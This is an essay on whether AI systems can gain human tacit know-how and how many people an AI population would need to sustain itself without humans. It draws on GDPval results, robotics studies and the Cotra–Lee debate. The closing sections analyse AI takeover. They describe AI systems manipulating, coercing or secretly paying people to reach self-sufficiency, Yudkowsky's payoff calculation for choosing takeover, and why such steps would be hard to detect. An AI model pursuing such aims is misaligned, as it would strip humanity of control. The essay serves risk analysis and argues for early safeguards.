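*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, explores what firms could do with such copies. Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each as good as its best human ones. A company could afford to train them more deeply than it could train any person, because it would spread the cost over every copy. If an expert model cost $100 million to train and the company ran 100,000 copies, the training would cost $1,000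 a copy. Patel also suggests copying whole teams that work well together, which would preserve what the members had learned about one another.

Copying alone adds no know-how. To learn more than one copy could, the copies have to gain different experience and then pool it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this pooling gives digital systems a large advantage over brains. It works in four steps:

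1. Engineers run identical copies of a model on many computers and give each copy different examples.
2. Each copy works out, for every weight, which small change would reduce its errors on its own examples.
3. The computers average these changes across all the copies.
4. Every copy applies the average.

If *w* is the set of weights, *g*₁ to *g*ₖ are the changes that *k* copies have worked out, and η sets the size of the step, every copy moves from *w* to

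*w* + η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) ÷ *k*

The copies are then identical again, and each has learned from the examples the others saw. Developers already train large models this way. People can't do this because no two brains are wired alike, so they have to teach one another by talking and demonstrating. Patel gives the related example of Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers.

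If 1,000 copies of an AI each worked in a different workshop, in nine days they would gather as many days of experience as a person does in a 40-year career. They would learn much less than that suggests if the workshops were alike, and no copy would have watched a machine age over a decade. Current models also tend to need many more examples than people do to learn a skill.

They generally can't keep learning on the job either, because developers fix the weights before customers use the model. An agent that discovers that a press jams in damp weather can leave a note for other agents. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a similar arrangement in its simulated test of humanoid robots. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes. But notes can't fully pass on tacit knowledge. A company can also record what its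 agents do and train a later version of the model on the records.

Merging what different copies have learned may be harder than the averaging formula suggests. Averaging works well when the copies do it after every small step and never drift far apart. If two copies each spent a year learning a different trade, they might come to use the same weights for different purposes, and averaging those weights could damage both skills. Patel suggests that a central model could learn from written summaries, exchange internal states with its copies, or have specific insights inserted into its weights. He is describing future AI systems that can do almost anything a person can, and is 25 per cent sure that his picture is roughly right. He therefore assumes that AI has already acquired tacit knowledge, and explains only how it would spread.

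Patel expects copies to specialise rather than each know everything. Facts take little space to store, so he thinks most models will share them, but complex skills and tacit knowledge seem to take up many more weights. He also expects each company to guard its data. General Motors could hire any number of Tesla's engineers without getting Tesla's driving model or the driving records it was trained on. Rival collectives would each hold part of an industry's know-how, as rival firms do now.

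Still, no single mind would need to hold all the know-how. An AI collective could spread it across specialised models and copy each one as needed, without waiting for new specialists to grow up and train. The limit on what one person can know is therefore a weak reason to doubt that such a collective could hold the know-how of many specialists.

### One model in 44 occupations

A person who did expert work in even five professions would be remarkable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests OpenAI's models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task is to produce something, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and evaluators judge whether the model's version is better than a professional's, as good or worse.

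The table shows how often evaluators judged a model's work at least as good as the professional's. The scores for the three oldest models come from Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, published when the test appeared in 2025, and the others come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published in April 2026.

| Model | At least as good as the professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.4% |
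| GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

If the newer scores are also based on the 220 public tasks, each has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the order of the last three is unreliable. But the rise since GPT-4o is far too large to be noise. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result.

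More recent results from Artificial Analysis are mixed. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models use tools to do the same kind of task, and judges compare pairs of results without knowing which model produced them. These comparisons give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra should win about 44 per cent of comparisons between them. The ratings only compare models with one another, so they don't show how either would do against a professional.

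Astra was better at longer work. On projects meant to take several weeks, with thousands of source files, it rated about 90 points above Sol, which corresponds to winning 63 per cent of comparisons. But on a test of reasoning about professional documents, it met every requirement in only 31 per cent of attempts. If each document had ten independent requirements, it would have met each one about 89 per cent of the time. A model can often write a better report than a professional even if most of its reports need correction.

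GDPval covers only a small part of what specialists know. Its 44 occupations are about a twentieth of the 840 in the US government's 2010 list, and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes them as far from representative of the American workforce. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that the median task takes an expert 2.34 hours and includes one reference file. Its researchers have prepared 83 more tasks in 36 additional occupations, with a median of four hours and six files, but their published results still use the original 220 tasks.

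The test also removes some of the know-how a professional would need, because an expert has already decided what needs doing and which file matters. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they had more context. Evaluators may also reward presentation. Gizmodo reported that Claude Opus 4.1, which scored highest in 2025, was especially strong on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Still, GDPval is good evidence that one model can do competent office work across more professions than any person could learn.

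### Know-how that nobody has written down

Know-how can be unwritten because people follow a rule that nobody has stated, or because what they do leaves no record. AI systems can often learn unstated rules from enough examples of people following them. Nobody has written a complete grammar of English, but language models have learned to write grammatical English from a great deal of English text.

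The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that AI built on rules and symbols would fail, because skilled people rely on know-how that rules cannot capture. His objection is much weaker against models that learn from examples, since nobody has to write the rules down. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), philosophers still disagree about whether such models have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that language models can have it as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which is roughly an internal structure that systematically produces the behaviour a rule describes. Davies himself denied that neural networks could have it. Collins and Thorne think that some tacit knowledge belongs to communities. If so, a model trained on records of individuals would miss it.

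Models can also put into words what experts can't. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into concrete steps for novices. This is direct evidence that some tacit knowledge can be written down, but the method works only where the experts' decisions leave a record. A hospital stores many of its doctors' decisions, but a steelworks probably has no record of how a furnace worker decided that the metal looked ready. A camera over the furnace could provide part of that record.

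A sceptical argument is strong only if the know-how missing from manuals is also missing from every other record an AI system could study, and would be hard to record in future.

### Practice on the job

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) gives the usual view that people must acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside more experienced colleagues. Written instructions are never complete, and people need judgement to apply them. In his Thought Economics interview, Hidalgo gives the example of Samuel Slater, who took English cotton-spinning know-how to the United States in 1789. Slater's backer, Moses Brown, profited from the mill but never learned the technology. Hidalgo thinks Brown could not have built another mill in California, while Slater's apprentices could have.

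*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help novices learn practical biology work in a laboratory without such a teacher. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The five tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

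Only four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent), so the difference is not meaningful. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent and 12 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

AI may have helped with parts of the work. Among the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as keeping samples sterile, or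 judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

The trial shows how well AI models from mid-2025 could pass know-how to untrained people through conversation. It doesn't show how well AI could do the physical work itself. The trial also weakens the claim that novices need an experienced colleague beside them. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet over half of the internet-only group managed it without one. The group did have weeks of practice in a real laboratory, and the trial doesn't suggest that they could have succeeded without it.

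Robots could give AI systems such practice. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed what robots could do without human control as of February 2026. The table shows their assessment of five industrial tasks.

| Task | Best evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items of varied weight and fragility | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists | Commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed | Works in the laboratory |
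| Connecting cables inside a computer | Robots can reach external ports, but none has attempted the whole job | Serious limits in the laboratory |
| Inserting small objects, such as a key in a lock | Usually three to five times slower than a person, often unreliable | Serious limits in the laboratory |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | One robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | Early research |

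Robots do best where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit them. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability, even though the flexible cables twist and sag. But Rivière and Denain found few cases of robots transferring a skill to new objects or places without much more training. Among household tasks, laundry folding and tidying were exceptions, which robots had done in homes they had never seen.

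A copied model can do what the original did in the same kind of robot and setting, but it may fail in a neighboring factory, which limits the value of copying. If each factory needs its own practice, a collective would have to learn a lot at each site even though it could copy its weights everywhere.

General-purpose language models are still poor at moving robots by themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them, mostly in simulation. When the models controlled a robotic arm directly, they completed kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time. None got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models could give only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked.

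The models did much better when they could supervise a separate network trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. The combination usually did worse than the network on its own, but with the best models the drop was small, and they could help with tasks that the network couldn't do alone. Berman and colleagues work at Anthropic, which made many of the models they tested, but they report failures as well as progress. Their results suggest that an AI collective could combine a language model with a network that has manual skills, much as a firm combines an engineer with a fitter, so no single model would need both kinds of know-how.

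### What Hidalgo thinks AI can learn

Hidalgo's view, as summarised in AI Snacks with Romy & Roby's *What AI Can't Learn with César Hidalgo*, is that AI supplies plenty of Rs, As and Ts in the economic Scrabble game but no Us or Es. Work that needs only the letters AI supplies speeds up, while work that needs the missing ones becomes the bottleneck. An organisation therefore gains most from AI if its people have skills the model lacks. For example, someone who knows how to design software gets far more from a coding agent than someone who doesn't.

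He sees AI as a telescope for exploring knowledge that people have already codified, most useful to those who know enough to catch its mistakes. He thinks it lacks judgement most of all, because it is clever but doesn't choose directions. According to the description of another interview, PodRocket's *The 3 Laws of Knowledge*, training an AI on written material doesn't capture knowledge, which is like a living organism that needs the right environment, the right people and constant exercise.

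That comparison fits people better than AI models, since stored weights don't deteriorate when unused. Hidalgo's point about the environment is stronger, because robots often lose their skills when their surroundings change. The Scrabble analogy is also persuasive, although the missing letters will not always be the same. The AI systems of 2024 were much worse at professional office work than those of 2026. It is harder to say whether AI will eventually acquire judgement. A company can measure how well a model writes a report, but it may take years to find out whether the model was right to recommend a new product.

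### A chip industry without its staff

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, consider whether AI systems could sustain themselves without people. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. He expects similar cases throughout the economy.

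Cotra has two replies. The first is that companies would already have trained AI systems on the tasks, because automating them is profitable. The companies could use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. In a chip factory, the score could be the share of chips that work. The second reply is that AI systems may learn well enough to fill the gaps themselves. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

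Training on the tasks requires a strong enough incentive, and it has to happen while the experts are still there or somebody is recording what they do. Lee was unsure that a factory would gain much from replacing its workers, since he thought most routine tasks were probably automated already. People remain partly because machines break down, and repairing them takes very specific know-how. Cotra answered that chip makers can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects, so automation would pay by making new factories easier to build. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but suspected that the real obstacle was the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge from Taiwan.

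If Lee is right about which tasks are left, the AI systems would have few examples to learn from, because the same fault seldom recurs on one machine. Pooling records from many machines would help. A fault that occurs once in ten years on each machine would occur about 100 times a year across 1,000 machines. But the machines would have to be similar, and their owners would have to share their records.

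Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that companies have less reason to train AI on the many small jobs that supply the chip industry. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these jobs together, as language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation through the same broad training. A Toyota Research Institute comparison reported by Rivière and Denain gives this some support. A broadly trained robot model, adapted to each task, did as well as or better than models trained on only one task in nearly all cases. But it needed extra training for each task, which is far from picking up an unfamiliar job in a mine.

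Learning by trial could cover whatever the training missed, but it might be slow. Suppose making a chip takes 1,000 settings, the AI systems know 990 of them, and a wrong setting shows up only in finished chips, two months later. They need two months if they can find all ten missing settings in one round of trials, but 20 months if each fault hides the next and they can fix only one per round. Running more copies of the AI systems wouldn't shorten each round.

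Berman and colleagues offer some support for Cotra's expectation that AI will get better at learning by trial and error. On two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers, most models did about equally well on their first attempts, but newer models improved much more over later attempts. Simulations suit this kind of learning, however, because each attempt is quick and costs almost nothing, whereas a mistake in a chip factory can ruin a batch or damage a machine.

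Both replies also depend on robots being able to do the work once AI knows what to do. Lee doubts that present robots are close to matching the human hand, and worries that they break down too often. Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack even the sensors to record what people feel when they handle objects. If Brooks is right, no amount of computing would make up for the missing data, and someone would first have to invent sensors to collect it. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars add lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to cameras. Cotra thinks the way robots are controlled is a bigger problem than their bodies.

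Lee's scenario is useful because it separates reading about an industry from being able to run it. Lee says only that a restart might take decades, and nobody has tested this. The scenario also removes everyone at once, whereas a collective that had already worked in the factories for years would start with much more than textbooks. Lee allows for this when he says that some AI might already have the information the others need.

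### What AI holds now and what it could learn

The table sorts some kinds of know-how by whether AI has them now, could gain them with access to workplaces, or might never gain them. The evidence for these judgements varies widely in quality, and those about the second group are predictions.

| Know-how | Does AI have it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Professional office work from a clear brief | Largely, now | Someone to write the brief and catch mistakes |
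| Moving varied objects in a warehouse designed for robots | Yes, now | Controlled surroundings and help with rare failures |
| Running and adjusting a particular machine | Could probably gain it | Records from the machine and permission to experiment |
| Manual work repeated in one factory, such as fitting connectors | Could gain much of it | Practice data, and retraining when the product changes |
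| Delicate work by touch | Unknown | Whether new sensors can replace human touch |
| Repairing faults that rarely occur | Unknown | Shared records, or fast learning by trial |
| Choosing what to try or make next | Unknown | Years of results to judge the choices by |
| Running a whole industry from mine to finished product | Unknown | All of the above, and coordination between them |

Access to workplaces would help more with some rows than with others. A year in a factory would give a collective thousands of examples of routine work but perhaps one of a serious breakdown. The collective may therefore learn nearly everything the factory's operators do on an ordinary day and still need them when something serious breaks down.

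Tests like GDPval can't settle the uncertain rows, because they begin with a well-defined task. A better test would put an AI collective in charge of one real production line for a year, with the experienced staff present but silent unless the line was about to stop or hurt someone. The researchers would count how often the staff had to step in and record what the staff knew that the collective didn't. They could then move the collective to a similar line elsewhere. If the staff there had to step in almost as often as the first staff did at the start, most of what the collective had learned would apply only to the first line.

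## How much know-how an AI population would need to survive without people

An AI population could survive without much of a modern economy's know-how. It would have no use for dentists, schools or toothpaste, and would only have to keep its computers running and replace them as they wore out. But there would be no people to supply the know-how it lacked, and missing just a few capabilities can leave an economy unable to make most complicated products.

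### Hanson's case against going it alone

The American economist Robin Hanson argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that people who expect dramatic technological change overrate how independent the new technologies will be. Autarky means doing without trade. Hanson suspects that futurists unconsciously picture the small tribes in which most people lived until a few centuries ago, which made nearly everything they used. Since then, towns, regions and countries have specialised. Shipping goods across the world looks wasteful, but specialists who work near one another get so much better at their jobs that the transport is well worth its cost.

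One of Hanson's examples is a space colony, which could import hardly any materials and use few methods from Earth. Europeans who settled in America, by contrast, could farm much as they had at home and largely supply themselves. Self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build than one in space, but he saw little interest even in those.

Another is nanotechnology, building things atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler had imagined factories the size of a refrigerator that could make any consumer product, including more factories, from a few chemicals. Hanson put manufacturing at about 15 per cent of GDP and the machines and buildings it uses at about 5 per cent. Nanotechnology would directly make only the 5 per cent cheap. To save most of the rest, the factory would also have to run itself, handling its own quality control, waste management and error recovery,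 which required much better AI than existed.

Hanson also doubted that a small group could improve its technology so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, because each field depends on advances in others. For example, smaller chips keep getting harder to design, and only a richer world can afford to keep designing them. A group could break away only with a technology that was powerful enough by itself and that the group could go on improving alone, and Hanson thought no such technology had ever existed.

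One of Hanson's guesses now looks wrong. He suspected that software would be collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program with broad, human-like abilities, but general-purpose language models already do competent office work in dozens of professions. His main argument is about cost and doesn't depend on that guess. He accepts that self-sufficiency is physically possible but doubts that anyone would choose it when trade makes them so much richer. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to trade, but much weaker evidence about what they could do if trade stopped.

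### Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson posted extracts from the essay in November 2008, during an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought one AI project might quickly outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed with part of the essay. In *Total Nano Domination*, from the same month, he wrote that someone who builds better software still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company. This dependence ties an AI project to its trading partners and slows it down, because its improvements can build on one another only in the work it does itself.

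Nanotechnology could make it easier for an AI population to survive without people, because a factory that builds from atoms can make spare parts from atoms found anywhere and build its own solar cells. Yudkowsky compared such a nanofactory with a modern computer sent back to 1950. Even the Soviet Union could not have used the computer to take over the world, since nobody could have made more of them. A nanofactory with a library of designs might be enough to do so, because it could make more nanofactories.

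He didn't expect anyone to reach this point overnight. A machine might make 25, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside. If the supply of chips stopped, none of these machines could make a complete copy of itself, but the owner of the 99 per cent machine would find it much easier to stockpile the one missing part.

In his comments on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky predicted that the people who run automated systems would look after larger and larger ones, until some systems needed no people at all. Automating one step gains little while people do the others, because the whole process still has to run at their speed. Automating the last steps that people do therefore gains the most. Hanson answered that automation need not make anyone self-sufficient, because different groups could each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another.

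Both could be right, because a world of fully automated firms might trade as much as Hanson expects and still carry on if people disappeared from it. A commenter on a later repost of Hanson's essay similarly argued that interdependence doesn't help people who aren't part of it. Yudkowsky also thought that several AI projects might trade improvements with one another and still leave people with nothing. Hanson's argument is therefore strong against a single small project that cuts itself off, but it doesn't show that AI systems as a whole would keep needing people.

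### What the AI systems would have to do

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, plus the chips, factories, power supply and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra proposed this in January 2026 as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which some people thought had already arrived.

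The table lists what an AI population would have to cover to survive without people. The last column gives rough guesses, assuming people left everything in working order.

| Part | What the AI systems would have to do | When a gap would start to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Run and repair power stations and the grid, and later build more | Hours or days |
| Repair | Maintain machines, cooling systems and buildings | Weeks |
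| Robots | Make, mend and replace the robots that do the physical work | Months |
| Chips | Make silicon wafers, etch circuits on them with lithography machines, and replace those machines | Years |
| Mines | Dig and refine materials such as very pure quartz | Years, if there are stocks |

Existing stocks would give the population time to learn. If 10 per cent of its chips failed each year, half would still work after about six and a half years. It wouldn't need to know how to make chips at first, as long as it could keep the power on and its robots working while it learned. Cotra expects that it could also make its software more efficient, and so run more copies on the same chips, until it ran out of improvements.

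Requiring the population to survive indefinitely makes the test much harder. It would have to find new materials as old sources ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself from rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what people know. A population that outlived people but failed after thirty years for lack of some metal wouldn't meet her definition.

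Know-how alone would not be enough either. AI systems might be able to run power stations that people still operated. If everyone then died, the systems might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years, because the companies that make AI and chips have strong reasons to automate, and few regulations or customers would slow them down. Such a short gap is plausible for chip factories but less so for mines and power lines, which are run by many owners in many countries.

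### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines take longer to spread than people expect, even after they work. Around 2020 he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship is far bigger now, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of situations about ten years ago, but how long the rest would take proved very hard to predict.

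These examples are relevant but a little unfair to Cotra. A lunch robot competes with cheap labour for small profits and a driverless taxi needs permission to use public streets, but a chip factory has neither problem.

The forecasts also reflect the disagreement between Cotra and Lee about robots. If Cotra is right that robots' main weakness is their software, progress in AI should soon make existing robots much more useful. Lee points out that a person can work for decades and that a cut finger heals. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but are nowhere near a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

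Much depends on the number of robots. Cotra says companies are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million in total by the end of the tenth year. The total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth.

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which fits her ten-year forecast. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years, which fits the same growth rate. Much of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from how many robots they think are necessary and when they start counting. Cotra suspects the growth may already have begun, while Lee doesn't think anyone has built the prototype yet.

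How long robots last could matter as much as how many are made. If each robot lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, only about 100,000 of the 5 million made in the tenth year would be working at any one time.

More recent news favours Cotra on software. In a March 2026 post titled "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she wrote that events were already starting to meet her January predictions. But this evidence concerns how fast AI systems are improving, so Lee could accept it without changing his view of robots' hands and motors.

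According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI could create a robot economy in months, partly by converting car factories, as governments converted factories in wartime. Cars and robots share many components, and places find it easiest to move into products similar to those they already make. However, converting car factories would not create the mines and chip factories needed to supply robot production, and people would have to do much of the work at first.

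At the other extreme, dnhkng claims in *Silicon Leash*, a personal blog post, that a superintelligence would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years. The post gives three reasons: a near-monopoly in the most advanced lithography machines, factories that cost $20 billion to $40 billion each, and tacit knowledge that nobody could replace. The first two are obstacles to building a rival industry quickly, but they matter less to AI systems that already run the existing one. The third raises the same dispute as Lee's example of a chip industry without its staff, and dnhkng's claim that nobody could design around this knowledge seems too strong.

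### Tens of millions of people

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, but she says she doesn't know the number. She wants somebody to map the whole production chain and count how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems.

Any estimate of the know-how needed depends on which jobs it includes. When Clara Collier interviewed Cotra and Lee, she pointed out that chips and energy are hard to separate from everything else, because someone has to mine the ores and organise the transport. A truck driver who carries quartz seems to belong in the estimate, but it is less clear whether the people who make the tyres or the farmers who feed the driver do.

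Suppose 5 million people work directly on AI's chips, data centres and electricity, and every job needs *a* further jobs to supply it, which need suppliers in turn. The total number of people is then

5 million ÷ (1 − *a*)

The total is 10 million if *a* is 0.5, 25 million if it is 0.8, and 50 million if it is 0.9. The 5 million is invented, but the formula shows that a guess of tens of millions could come mostly from indirect jobs. Many of those jobs exist only because human workers need things like food and housing. Robot miners would not need either, but people or machines would have to make the robots.

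Shared factories also make it easy to underestimate how many workers AI depends on. Suppose a steelworks has 3,000 staff and sells 1 per cent of its steel to data centres. A proportional count would assign 30 of the staff to AI, but 30 people could not run the works, and without the other 2,970 the data centres would get no steel. An AI population that took over would have to run the whole works for a hundredth of its output, or build a smaller one and make steel less efficiently. The same is true of ports, railways and chemical plants that serve many industries.

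AI's dependence on people is easiest to see in construction. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists skilled labour among the constraints on AI's growth in the United States. Companies have raised the money and secured the chips, but they can't wire, cool or commission a data centre without electricians, pipefitters, welders and other skilled workers. In April 2025 Google announced a $10 million grant to train electricians.

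### Ways to need fewer people

Work that is mostly done by robots can still require many people. If the AI industry needs the work of 30 million people and robots take over 99 per cent of it, 300,000 people are still needed. Robots would have to do 99.99 per cent to reduce that number to 3,000.

Lee thinks that the remaining people would be hard to concentrate in a few places, so a few thousand wouldn't be enough. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the robot there fails, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. If AI depended on 100,000 such sites and each needed one person on hand at all hours, it would need about 420,000 people working 40 hours a week, even if they had little to do. Each person could cover several sites if failures were rare and the sites could wait.

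General-purpose robots would help most with this scattered work, because one machine could do many rare jobs. But Lee expects companies to prefer cheaper specialised robots, such as an arm bolted to the factory floor, with a person to bring it parts and fix it. He therefore treats humanoid robot production as the main sign to watch, and will think he was wrong if it grows fast, even if the robots have clumsy hands.

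Another way is for AI systems to provide the know-how while people provide only manual labor. Cotra imagines an AI system directing unskilled workers who wear head cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he guesses it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. It is unclear whether such instructions would work. AI advice didn't help novices complete the core tasks in the biology trial, but consulting a model is different from having an AI system watch and correct each movement.

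Simpler designs, like that of a 1909 toaster, would reduce the know-how needed. Lee suggests that machines with bigger knobs could suit robots with poor hands. Chips are the most important example. AI systems don't strictly need the most advanced ones, and older kinds can be made with less demanding machines, but they use more electricity for the same amount of computing. If an older chip did a tenth as much computing per unit of energy, the same AI population would need ten times as much power or would have to think more slowly. A population that only wanted to survive might accept this, but one competing with rivals could not.

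The most radical option is to abandon the present chip industry. Cotra thinks AI systems might invent tiny machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. The AI systems would then need hardly any of the know-how that now goes into quartz mines and lithography, but they would first have to discover know-how that nobody has. Lee thinks this could take decades. Cotra is unwilling to give the idea a very low probability, because she expects systems far more intelligent than people to discover new technology much faster.

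### What dependence implies for a takeover

AI systems that still needed people would have a reason not to kill everyone, since they would destroy themselves too. This is why Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone. The need for people is a good argument that present AI systems won't rapidly cause human extinction, but only if they judge their own dependence correctly and care about surviving. A system might wrongly believe that its robots could cope without people, or pursue a goal that didn't require it to survive.

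AI systems' dependence on people is much weaker protection against losing control. Kings have always depended on farmers, but farmers have seldom ruled. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks. The systems could also manipulate, coerce or pay people to build what they needed to become self-sufficient, perhaps in secret. She therefore argues against waiting until AI systems are self-sufficient to put safeguards in place.

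The number of people AI systems would need also matters. If they needed 10 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or one in 800, they would have no direct reason to protect the rest, though many of the others would be feeding, teaching or caring for those 10 million. Cotra is most concerned about the number falling to thousands or hundreds. At that point, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could keep the AI systems going against everyone else's wishes.

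Yudkowsky considered an AI system that has just gained nanotechnology nobody else has. He gave it a payoff of 10 for sharing the technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over. If the system still depended on people, and would get nothing if it took over and then failed to sustain itself, taking over would have the higher average payoff whenever its chance of surviving without people was above 1 per cent. If the payoff for taking over were 20, that chance would have to be above 50 per cent. Dependence on people therefore deters a system only if it doesn't have too much to gain from taking over. A patient system could avoid the risk by trading until it no longer needed people.

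Hanson objected to treating such situations as wars, because most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely hurt others much. He hoped that firms with new technology would let themselves become dependent on one another because they expected others to do the same. dnhkng similarly argues that neither AI nor people can safely turn on the other. Both arguments are sensible while the dependence lasts. But companies have good commercial reasons to remove people from each step of production, so AI's dependence on people could end without any AI system trying to escape it.

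Cotra suggests watching for AI systems taking steps towards self-sufficiency, but a system trying to become self-sufficient would be hard to notice, because a chip company that automates its repairs takes the same steps for profit. She expects a period in which AI systems do most of the research, robots are common, and nobody can tell whether the few people still working are irreplaceable. Strikes and holidays would give some evidence, since an automated power station or mine that runs for a month without its staff probably doesn't need them for routine work. They would give much less evidence about whether it needs staff to fix breakdowns that happen once in ten years.
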